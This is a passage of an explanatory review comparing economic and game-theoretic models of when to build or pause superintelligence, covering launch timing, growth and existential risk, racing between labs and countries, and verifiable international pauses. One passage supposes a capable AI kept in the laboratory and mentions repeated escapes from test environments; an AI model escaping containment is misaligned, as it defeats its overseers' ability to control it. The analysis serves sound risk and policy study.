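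A strict ceiling can do harm if research is unproductive. If research productivity were a quarter of the fitted value, a lab that slowed just enough to stay under the ceiling would take more than four extra years. Its monthly hazard would be low, but the longer exposure would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 95 percent.

A lab can also do more safety research without slowing capability research, by using chips that would otherwise serve its customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares this with taking the chips from capability research. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the takeoff period, and the lab does most of the extra safety work early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in a scenario with lower initial risk. Every advance in capability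 still arrives on its original date. The best rule Gan tested for the same loss of value could also slow capability research, but it lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point. A year-long pause reduces the risk more, but a government unable to impose one could still get part of the benefit by shifting chips from customers to safety research.

The extra safety work should come early, and an early pause is usually best, because knowledge can reduce only the risks that come after it is gained. A later start could be better for both if research productivity rose fast enough as AI improved.

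### Why the two models disagree

The two recommendations are closer than they look. Gan's "immediate" pause begins once AI can already automate software engineering, which Bostrom might count as late. Neither model shows that stopping earlier would be better. If those first systems were already close enough to superintelligence for researchers to learn from them, Phase 2 would begin near the start of Gan's takeoff period, and both models would support a pause then.

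The two models do conflict if Phase 2 starts at the end of the takeoff period. By then, the hazard during a pause in Gan's scenario is 0.6 a month, so the first month would carry a chance of catastrophe above 40 percent. In Bostrom's main version, the system poses no danger until launch, and people die at the usual rate while researchers study it. Even in his pessimistic version, 5 percent of people die each year, which is far below the risk in Gan's scenario.

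The answer therefore depends largely on whether developers can study a very capable system without exposing the world to it. Bostrom imagines researchers running it in constrained environments before they deploy it widely. Gan's state hazard covers systems in use, and the model has no separate setting for a system kept in the laboratory. A pause at month 17 would be worthwhile only if containment removed at least about 70 percent of the state hazard during the pause. Good evidence that containment works would favour Bostrom's late pause, and repeated escapes from test environments would favour Gan's early one.

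The models also make different assumptions about how well knowledge transfers from one generation of AI to the next and how much more productive research becomes when the system arrives. Nobody has measured either quantity. In Gan's baseline, everything researchers learn from the first system protects all later ones. Bostrom expects only moderate gains from studying precursors, because the algorithms that matter most do not exist yet. His burst of progress is also much sharper than the tripling of productivity that Gan tests. In the example above, the yearly decline in risk goes from 10 to 90 percent when the system arrives, which corresponds to research becoming about 22 times as productive.

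Gan says the scenario's numbers are judgments, not estimates. The 18 months, the two probabilities and the year's lead come from the AI Futures Project's example. Gan chose the steepness of the hazard, the equal split between state and step hazard, and the effect of extra computing power. The formula for the value of a month doesn't depend on these numbers, but month 15.9 and the 15 percent do.

The baseline also counts no hazard after the takeoff period. It assumes that once AI outperforms top experts and people still control it, it can help to align its successors. If the danger continued, more hazard would remain at every date, so what is learned late could reduce more of it, which strengthens the case for delaying late. One rule Gan tests slows development mainly near the end, by making labs do their research with older models. It lowers the probability of catastrophe by 7 percentage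 points in the baseline, but by 30 if the final system's state hazard persists and then declines as research continues. An ordinary pause at month 17, however, would become worthwhile only if the hazard remaining after the takeoff period were about 1.5, which is more than the total hazard of the takeoff period at full speed.

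## What do economic growth models say about speed?

The timing models change the date of one technology and leave the rest of the economy unchanged. Economists have also asked whether humanity is more likely to survive if technology as a whole advances faster or slower. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner (2019) suggested that people are living through a "time of perils", when technology is advanced enough to destroy them but they are not yet rich enough to be willing to spend much on safety. In a December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

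### Crossing a dangerous stage faster

The simplest model, in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's December 2024 version, makes the yearly hazard depend only on the level of technology. Some levels are more dangerous than others. Many people might be able to engineer viruses, for example, before anyone can produce vaccines quickly. Technology passes through each level once, so the total hazard is the sum over all levels of

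yearly hazard at that level × years spent there.

Faster progress shortens the time spent at each stage. Suppose a dangerous stage carries a hazard of 1 percent a year and leads to a safe one. Crossing it in 20 years gives a total hazard of 0.20, which means an 18.1 percent chance of catastrophe. Crossing it in 10 years halves the total hazard to 0.10 and lowers the chance to 9.5 percent.

Acceleration can still look dangerous to people at the time. Suppose a milder stage comes first and carries a risk of 0.1 percent a year for 20 years. Doubling the speed of technology brings the dangerous stage forward to year 10, so the risk over the first 20 years rises from 2 to 10 percent. But the dangerous stage is then over by year 20, when at normal speed it would only be starting. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out in their slides from January 2025 that concern for the short term can therefore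 be a reason to slow technology. In Bostrom's 2014 book, by contrast, concern for the far future favoured delaying superintelligence.

The result holds only if later technology is safe. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe comes eventually at any speed, and faster progress may bring it sooner. Stopping doesn't help either, because a society that stays forever at a dangerous level of technology faces the lasting hazard in Binder's argument.

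Everything that affects the risk must also speed up together. Suppose technology will reach a dangerous stage in 20 years, and that stage ends only when countries agree on controls, which will take 40 years from now however fast technology moves. Doubling the speed of technology then starts the dangerous stage in 10 years instead of 20 but doesn't change when it ends, so it lasts 30 years instead of 20.

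| Case | Risk in the first 20 years | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Everything twice as fast | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Technology twice as fast, controls still in year 40 | 10.4% | 26.7% |

### Safety spending in a richer society

Nothing in the simple model explains why later technology should be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption to lower the hazard, for example by banning a risky production method or paying for pandemic detection. Let A be the most that society could consume with its technology, and x the fraction of it that society does consume. The yearly hazard is

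constant × A^α × x^β.

Because α is positive, better technology is more dangerous if x stays the same. The model also assumes that β is larger than α, so the hazard would fall if a society kept its consumption fixed and put all further growth into safety.

How much the planner spends on safety depends on γ, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, whereas Bostrom's γ of 0.26 applied to years of life. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and each doubling closes half the remaining gap. If γ is above 1, a rich society gains little from more goods and has a great deal to lose, so it gives up a growing share of its potential consumption for safety.

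The hazard then rises while society is poor enough to accept new dangers for growth, and falls once it is richer. Economists call this inverted U a Kuznets curve and have used it to describe pollution. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard never falls fast enough, and catastrophe is certain in the long run even under the planner's best policy.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a case in which γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2 percent a year and today's hazard is 0.1 percent a year. The hazard peaks at roughly 0.16 percent in about 25 years, then declines slowly, in the long run by about 0.4 percent of its value a year. Humanity has about a 65 percent chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe. With these numbers, safety spending would rise too slowly to prevent catastrophe if technology grew only in proportion to the fourth power of time.

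Faster growth helps in this model partly because it makes people rich sooner. The prospect of a richer future also makes survival more valuable, which justifies more safety spending today. But in the simulation, an instant leap to the technology of ten years from now raises the chance of long-run survival by only about 0.7 percentage points.

### When speed is neutral or harmful

Developing a technology can also be dangerous, as with a risky virus experiment or the launch of an untested AI. This is transition risk, and Gan uses the same distinction for the months of AI takeoff. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent transition risk by letting the yearly hazard grow with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time, so the total hazard over the same stretch of progress changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1).

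The next table applies this to a stretch of technology that carries an 18.1 percent risk at normal speed, with no change in safety policy.

| ζ | Risk at double speed | Effect of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | Helpful |
| 0.5 | 13.2% | Helpful |
| 1 | 18.1% | Neutral |
| 1.5 | 24.6% | Harmful |
| 2 | 33.0% | Harmful |

Speed doesn't change the total risk if each experiment carries a fixed risk, whether people run it alone or alongside others. In an earlier model, the economist Charles Jones compares such experiments to Russian roulette. Pulling the trigger six times in an hour is as dangerous as six times in a year, and only stopping before the next pull lowers the risk. Speed raises the total risk if experiments are more dangerous together than in sequence, for instance because people have no time to learn from one before they begin the next.

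Safety policy can widen the range of conditions under which acceleration helps. Once the planner has begun to spend on safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). If β and γ are both 2, that limit is 3 instead of 1. This happens because the greater danger of fast progress prompts more safety spending, and the model assumes that one safety measure covers every experiment under way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases but not for safety equipment that each laboratory needs. Alignment work includes both kinds of measure, since a published method can protect many models but an auditor can test only one at a time.

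When existing and new technologies are both dangerous, the safest speed is above zero but below the maximum. Suppose existing technology adds a total hazard of 0.20 over a stretch of progress at normal speed, and new experiments add 0.05, with ζ equal to 2. Doubling the speed lowers the total from 0.25 to 0.20, but doubling the speed again raises the total back to 0.25. If the experiments instead added 0.80 at normal speed, half speed would be safest.

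2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the December 2025 version, concludes that risk must be "outrun" and that caution should go into choosing a direction rather than slowing down. This conclusion is stronger than the model supports. A passage that 2PM quotes allows for a finite safest growth rate, and a society growing faster than that would lower its risk by slowing down.

### Speeding up everything or speeding up AI

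Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result concerns technology in general, with AI as one example alongside nuclear weapons and biotechnology. They study an acceleration that brings every technology forward equally, whereas speeding up or pausing AI alone changes the order in which technologies arrive. They acknowledge that supporting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may lower pandemic risk more than speeding or slowing all research.

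The timing models assume a selective pause, in which alignment research continues while the launch is delayed. Slowing the whole economy would delay both the research and the launch, and would also keep people exposed to nuclear weapons and engineered diseases for longer. Someone can therefore favour faster economic growth and a slower approach to superintelligence.

In the simulation, gaining ten years of general progress at once raised the chance of survival by only 0.7 percentage points. In the base case, launching superintelligence now instead of after ten more years of research raises the transition risk from 7 to 20 percent. An acceleration that brought the launch forward without also bringing alignment research forward could therefore easily do more harm than good.

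In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, much of the benefit of growth comes from bringing strict regulation sooner. They add that their paper is therefore not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

### How long to run a risky AI

Jones's later work addresses AI directly. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), a planner can run an AI that makes consumption grow quickly but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and must decide when to switch it off. Jones's 2023 working-paper version derives the rule: keep running the AI while

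g > δ × v.

Here g is the yearly growth that AI brings, δ is the yearly extinction risk, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. In the United States v is about 6, because people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year.

Jones assumes that consumption grows 10 percent a year while the AI runs. If the extinction risk is 1 percent a year, running the AI for another year is worthwhile, because the risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption and growth adds 10 percent. If the risk is 2 percent, the equivalent loss is 12 percent, so the planner never switches the AI on. The loss and the gain are equal at a risk of about 1.7 percent. Jones made up the 1 and 2 percent figures to illustrate the trade-off.

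As people grow richer, they value life more relative to extra goods. At a 1 percent risk, the planner stops when v reaches 10, and how soon that happens depends on γ. Consumption has to rise 55-fold first if γ is 1, but only by 57 percent if γ is 2. In the second case, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's.

| γ | Consumption when AI stops | Years of running AI | Total extinction risk |
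|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

People with lower incomes would accept more risk. With γ equal to 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept AI if the yearly risk is below 4 percent, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept it only if the risk is below about 0.8 percent. This matches Bostrom's conclusion that people who are badly off have more reason to want an early launch.

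Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find a similar divide in a model where the extinction hazard rises with consumption up to a limit. If the model's equivalent of γ is above 1, the planner tolerates very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth. If it is 1 or below, the planner tolerates far more risk, and the amount depends more on how much AI speeds up growth.

### Longer lives

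Jones's second model is closer to a launch decision, because the planner either adopts AI permanently, at a one-time risk of extinction, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or immediately becomes infinite, and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The table shows the highest one-time risk that the planner should accept.

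| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because the wellbeing it provides has an upper limit. That limit doesn't apply to gains from longer life. Jones describes existential risk and lower mortality as "in the same units", so a cut in mortality can offset a rise in existential risk.

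At the base case's 20 percent transition risk, the planner would reject a launch today if AI only made people richer and γ were 2. The planner would have to wait at least thirteen years for the risk to fall below 4.9 percent. If AI also halved the death rate, launching today would be better than never launching. Waiting might be better still, but this model can't test that because it has no option to launch later. Jones notes that delay may be best while safety work can still lower the risk.

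A planner who cares more about future generations is more cautious if AI only raises consumption. But if AI also halves the death rate, a very low discount rate raises the acceptable risk to about 91 percent when γ is 2 and consumption becomes infinite. This is partly because the birth rate stays the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones also considers a fixed number of births each year, in which case doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

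These high limits come from comparing AI now with no AI ever, which would deny longer lives to all future generations. A ten-year delay would deny them only to people who die before the launch, so an impersonal planner can accept a 50 percent risk of extinction when the alternative is no AI ever and still prefer to wait ten years. Jones also treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones acknowledges that this could lower the limits.

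### Growth without AI and safety from a pause

In Jones's first model, growth stops when AI is switched off, so the model probably overstates the loss from switching it off. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds 2 percent growth without AI and spreads the risk over time. In one setting, these changes shorten the best period for running AI from 37 years to 15, and in another the planner no longer runs AI at all. The changes matter less when AI brings much faster growth.

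Houlden then tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, assuming AI would bring 30 percent growth. The pause improves the expected outcome only if extra consumption loses value slowly and either the discount rate is low or the safety gain is the larger of the two. The largest gain is 3.27 percent in the discounted value of the future, while the losses in other cases are around 0.4 percent. Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, but reported in August 2025 that a coding error had affected those results and that the corrected results included worthwhile pauses missing from the original ones.

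In these models, making AI safer can raise the total risk, because the planner responds by running it for longer. If the yearly risk in Jones's first model falls from 1 to 0.9 percent, a planner with a γ of 1 runs the AI for 51 years instead of 40, and the total extinction risk rises from 33 to 37 percent. With a γ of 2, it rises from 4.4 to 4.8 percent. A planner who wanted only to minimise extinction risk would not respond to safer AI by running it for longer.

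### Does wealth bring safety?

Jones's models support one part of Aschenbrenner's hope, since richer people have more reason to spend money on survival. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that this makes the future safe. According to a summary of his *High risk, low reward*, he considers Aschenbrenner's early growth model the best argument that humanity is in a temporary time of perils. But in that model the danger comes from consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology, such as knowledge of how to build a dangerous virus, which a society could still have if it consumed less.

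Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the newer model survives this criticism because its hazard rises with the level of technology. That answers the objection, but the conclusion still depends on β being larger than α, so that money can reduce danger faster than technology creates it. If β were smaller, even a society that put all its growth into safety could not prevent catastrophe without giving up nearly all consumption. Nobody has measured either number for AI. The assumption is plausible if alignment mainly requires paying for more tests and staff, but less so if researchers lack a basic idea that money cannot quickly buy.

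Actual spending on reducing AI risk is also far from what the planner would choose. Jones takes up the question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). Jones's earlier paper values a life at $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to an average American, or two and a half years of consumption. Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, an eighth of consumption. Even a programme that removed only a tenth of the risk would be worth more than 1 percent of consumption each year.

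Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, or little more than one cent per person. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this probably greatly understates the total sacrifice, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and spending that also prevents smaller disasters. But they acknowledge work arguing that current policy is far from optimal. If policy stays poor, growth may raise the danger without prompting the expected policy response.

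The timing also makes the model harder to apply to AI. In the 2024 simulation, the planner gives up nothing for safety until the hazard peaks, about 25 years after the start. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this potentially unappealing and say that a small change to the model would remove it without affecting the long run. Still, a society that might build superintelligence within ten years cannot rely on becoming much richer first.

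### Learning about harm before adopting

In the models so far, waiting helps because research makes the technology safer. Waiting can also help because people learn whether the technology is dangerous. Suppose a planned AI system has a 20 percent chance of having a fatal flaw that no research can fix. If the flaw exists, a year of study has a 50 percent chance of finding it, and people would then abandon the system. If the year carries a 1 percent risk of some other catastrophe, waiting lowers the total risk from 20 to about 11 percent, provided that surviving without the system counts as a success.

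Jones cites Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), who show that it can be best to delay a transformative technology when its harms are partly irreversible, because waiting avoids a decision that people could not reverse. Their result covers transformative technologies in general, with AI as the leading example. Gans (2025) also studies adoption while society learns about harms.

Whether delay has any value depends on how people learn. If a fatal flaw appears only when a system is in use, a year of study reveals nothing and raises the total risk in the example from 20 to 20.8 percent. People would then learn more from a small early release than from waiting, but only if they could withdraw the system after seeing a problem. Barnett doubts the value of a pause for a similar reason.

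A regulator may not know in advance how evidence about the dangers will arrive. In a 2026 paper cited by Gan, Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a regulator who wants the strongest worst-case guarantee, however that evidence arrives, should set an adaptive speed limit. This limit lets development speed up or slow down as evidence comes in, unlike a launch date fixed at the start. Planning for the worst case can sacrifice benefits if the technology turns out to be safe. For superintelligence, the limit would also have to respond to evidence from weaker systems, since a failed launch might leave nobody able to use what it revealed.

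## What changes when no single actor controls the date?

The best launch date for humanity matters only if those who can launch are willing to wait for it. Binder pointed out that a government or company may face dangers that humanity as a whole does not. Many wars that would destroy a government would leave most people alive, so the government's interim hazard is higher than humanity's, which gives it reason to accept a riskier launch.

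### Private and collective thresholds

An actor should launch once the transition risk falls to its threshold, d/(d + r), where d is the yearly hazard it faces while waiting and r is the rate at which progress reduces the transition risk. With base-case progress, the threshold is about 1 percent for humanity, which faces an interim hazard of 0.1 percent a year, and about 49 percent for an actor with a 10 percent yearly chance of losing everything it values. At today's 20 percent transition risk, humanity should wait 29 years, but that actor should launch immediately, as should any other actor whose private hazard is above about 2.6 percent a year.

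A private hazard can also come from the race itself. If a government thinks a rival has a 10 percent chance each year of launching first, and regards a rival's launch as no better than its own destruction, its hazard is 10 percent a year even in peacetime. The rival may reason the same way, in which case each side's readiness to launch increases the other's.

Binder adds that publishing a safety technique could increase existential risk by making a launch safe enough for a selfish actor but not for everyone else. If today's transition risk were 60 percent, the actor with the 49 percent threshold would wait about two years. If a published technique cut the risk to 45 percent, that actor would launch at once.

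Publishing the technique does harm only if something would have stopped the actor during the two years before the later launch. Otherwise, publishing lowers the total risk from 49 to 45 percent. If an international agreement were due to take effect after one year and hold everyone to humanity's threshold, the launch would come after about 39 years, with a total risk of about 5 percent. Publishing the technique before the agreement took effect would raise that risk to 45 percent.

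### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The teams differ in skill, and each chooses how much care to take. Care makes a team's AI safer but slows the team down. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, and ranges from zero, where it does not mind who wins, to one, where a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

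Suppose two teams know each other's skill. The leader's AI is safe with probability s, and the leader's advantage in skill is worth Δ on the same scale. To win, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. If it accepts defeat instead, its payoff is s × (1 − e), where e is its enmity. It accepts defeat as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest level of safety the leader can choose and still win.

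If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, the winning AI is safe only 30 percent of the time. Halving the enmity raises this to 60 percent. Teams that know they are equally skilled take no safety precautions, while teams that don't know where they stand have less reason to cut safety. In the model, information about rivals can therefore increase the danger.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends a larger share on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

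Once a market passes a critical size, firms keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Restricting computing power can therefore lower or raise the risk. Extra resources always bring the technology sooner in this model, but their effect on the risk reverses at the critical size. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a few well-funded firms may spend some of the extra money on safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A firm that could credibly commit to moving slowly would also lead its rivals to slow down.

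### Can a large enough catastrophe deter a launch?

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, originally titled *The Suicide Region*, that the prospect of a catastrophe, however terrible, would not hold everyone back. In the model, two countries each decide when to launch. The first to launch takes nearly the whole prize, and a failed launch ruins both equally.

Each country compares launching first with letting its rival launch. The expected loss from ruin is the same whichever country launches, so it cancels out. If the winner takes everything, a country launches as soon as the prize times the chance of success exceeds the cost of launching, no matter how bad ruin would be.

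The next table uses the base case's 20 percent transition risk and a launch cost of 10, in arbitrary units.

| Cost of ruin to each country | Prize that triggers a launch | Prize needed for the launcher to gain | Prize needed for the two countries together to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 112.5 |

Tan calls the range between the first two prizes the suicide region, and it widens as the loss from ruin grows. With a prize of 30 and a loss of 100 from ruin, launching first has an expected value of −6, while letting the rival launch has a value of −20. Each country therefore prefers to launch first, although both would be better off if neither launched, which has a value of zero.

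The result depends on the assumption that the rival will launch if given the chance. Tan defends this assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, and contrasts the model with a 2025 one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, an American research organisation. In the RAND model, countries decide whether to race before the race starts, and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. Abraham, Kavner and Moon still suggest that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

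Overconfidence makes the race worse. Suppose a country believes its own launch has an 80 percent chance of success and its rival's only 75 percent. If the loss from ruin is 100, the smallest prize that would make the country launch falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If the loss is 200, it falls to zero. The governments most afraid of a catastrophe could then be the quickest to launch, each hoping to prevent the other from causing it.

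Tan proposes two remedies. A country could post collateral that it would lose if it launched without an independent safety certificate. To close the gap completely, the collateral would have to be twice the cost of ruin. Tan accepts that this is impossible for a global catastrophe, though smaller sums would still help. The other remedy is to promise the loser a share of the prize. If the cost of ruin is 100, a 40 percent share would remove the incentive to launch too early, but the loser would have to trust a country with overwhelming power to keep its promise.

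### When rivals can see each other stop

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that competition need not end in disaster if firms can watch each other. In their model, two firms improve their technology until each decides to stop for good. Every advance by the leader risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning money from what they have built.

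A firm weighs the percentage gain in profit from further progress against the chance of disaster, much as Binder's planner weighs safer launches against the interim hazard. Suppose another month of progress would raise a firm's profit by 5 percent if its rival were level with it and made no progress, but by only 2 percent if it had no serious rival. A monopolist would stop when the hazard reached 2 percent a month. Two competitors may go further, because each gains by pulling ahead, but they stop by the time the hazard reaches 5 percent. At that point a firm can stop without falling behind, because its rival will see that it has stopped and do the same.

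In this model, unlike in Tan's, greater danger brings an earlier stop because one firm's restraint changes what the other does.

The result requires both quick detection and trust. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can become self-sustaining. With faster but imperfect monitoring, they eventually stop, though each would like the other to stop first. If a firm has little trust that its rival is rational enough ever to stop, neither stops and disaster is certain. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can make matters worse for a while, because a firm that might have stopped unconditionally now waits for proof that its rival has stopped.

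Statements by industry leaders are consistent with this account. Fudenberg and Koh quote Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if everyone else did. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such remarks are easy to make, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give a reason they could be sincere, since common rules relieve every firm of the pressure to cut back on safety.

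*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage leads firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also delay deployment to learn from their rivals' experiments.

### How long can two countries keep a pause?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the takeoff model to a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader halts, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes.

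If both countries pause, the capability gap between them stays the same. But both keep installing chips, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a follower that secretly restarted would catch up. It would take 8.6 months after a one-year pause and 5.7 months after a two-year pause.

Gan models two countries that have agreed to pause, and assigns each a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time, but only 1 if it is, because its rival then restarts. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32 percent. Cheating becomes harder to deter as the time to catch up shrinks, because inspectors must work harder to achieve that chance. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5.

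| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Monitoring cost per country | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The agreement can last until month 18.9. If the leader needs a month to restart after discovering a breach, it can last only until month 14.8. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules it out from the start. If both countries also promised to do the same safety research, and inspectors could verify it, cooperation would become more valuable and could last until month 25.5.

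Countries that are more alike have less time to react. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything. At Gan's basic monitoring cost, no agreement between the two could begin.

The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and they change considerably with the much higher risks from the takeoff scenario. A race would then be so dangerous that a leader who caught the follower cheating would prefer to keep waiting, so the leader's threat to restart would not be credible. Only after six months of safety research would a race be safe enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

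Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive, even if the lead is temporary. In the model, a follower that cheats from the first day would pass the leader but then have nobody to copy. The leader could wait the full 36 months and still be the first to develop AI that outperforms top experts, in month 39.6. If only developing that AI first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

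### When a domestic limit raises global risk

A country that limits its own AI companies can make the world less safe. When Gan considers the leading country alone, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers its chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and making its researchers use older models lowers it to 68 percent. But when a second country is racing to catch up, the chance that either country causes a catastrophe rises from 80 to 97 percent under the ceiling and to 87 percent under the older-model rule.

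Both limits slow the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff period. The follower then has time to catch up, which leaves two countries running highly dangerous systems at once. The follower also does safety research at only half the leader's full-speed rate.

Slowing down earlier works better. If the leader devotes 5 percent of its computing power to making AI more capable and 25 percent to safety throughout the takeoff period, the global risk is 41 percent. If it instead pauses for a year at the start and moves its capability researchers' chips to safety, the risk is 29 percent.

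A joint one-year pause lowers the risk only slightly further, to 27 percent. But a joint pause can last longer, whereas the leader would lose its lead if it paused alone for more than 12 months. A two-year joint pause lowers the risk to 7 percent.

These figures assume that the first country to complete the takeoff can end the danger from the other country, perhaps by defending the world against that country's AI. If the second country instead completes its own takeoff, a two-year joint pause leaves a 79 percent risk. In Gan's scenario, the risk therefore depends more on what happens after the first country succeeds than on whether a one-year pause is joint or unilateral.

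### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom thinks that technical difficulty and competition largely determine when superintelligence becomes possible, while leaders may have more choice over a final pause before launch. The racing models cast doubt on whether leaders would have that choice, because a rival has the strongest reason to launch just when the leader is ready and pausing. Tan expects reliable verification to keep two countries calm while neither can launch, but to set off a sprint once one of them comes close.

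Bostrom also warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good. The risks depend on whether a leading developer uses up its lead, one country imposes a moratorium, or many countries agree to a ban.

A developer can pause without anyone's permission, but a less careful rival may then launch first. In the base case, a year's pause lowers the developer's transition risk from 20 to 18 percent. If a rival's launch would carry a 40 percent risk, the pause raises total risk when it gives the rival more than about a 9 percent chance of launching first. A developer that overestimates its lead could easily give the rival a larger chance than that.

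A national moratorium stops domestic companies from racing each other, but foreign companies can continue. Gan calculates that a country with no foreign rival should devote 0.06 percent of its computing power to making AI more capable, which would leave a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. If the country had a rival, devoting only 0.06 percent would lose it the lead after about 14 months. Keeping the lead would require at least 0.85 percent, and the global risk would then be 72 percent.

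Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That is half of Gan's figure, which assumes the follower will slow down as it runs out of ideas to copy. If the shorter estimate is right, a national pause could end before researchers had learned much from it.

An international ban removes the main reason to race if it covers everyone and countries believe it will last. A secret programme would face no open competition, and might belong to the government least willing to accept inspections. Countries outside the ban could also catch up. Scher and colleagues think a deal between the United States and China without global enforcement would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years.

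### The case for an international agreement

Supporters of an agreement take these failures as reasons to make it global and verifiable. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that offers other countries security and access to AI infrastructure. Countries that refused could face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt their work on superintelligence if necessary.

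The plan relies on tracking computer chips, because advanced AI requires thousands of specialised ones that few companies can make. Coalition governments would search for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would check whether companies were running existing AI or training new models.

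Such controls could also slow the loss of response time that Gan describes. The time to respond shrinks because a cheating country can use all the chips it has installed during the pause. If inspectors controlled those chips, or the treaty limited new ones, a longer pause would give a cheating country much less extra computing power. Better algorithms would still be a problem, so the proposal also restricts some research and uses interviews and whistleblowers to help detect violations.

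Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead and some of AI's benefits, risk leaking secrets through inspections, and create openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction intolerable. They also want governments to prepare soon, because chips may spread and AI may begin to improve itself before monitoring is in place. This conflicts with Bostrom's worry that an early pause could use up public support before it does much good. A staged agreement, with the inspection system built first and the limits tightened later, would ease the conflict.

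*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. With Gan's payoffs, both sides also do better under mutual restraint than in a race, but racing remains an equilibrium even after they sign an agreement, because neither benefits from stopping alone. Each government needs to believe that the danger is serious and that its rival believes this too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

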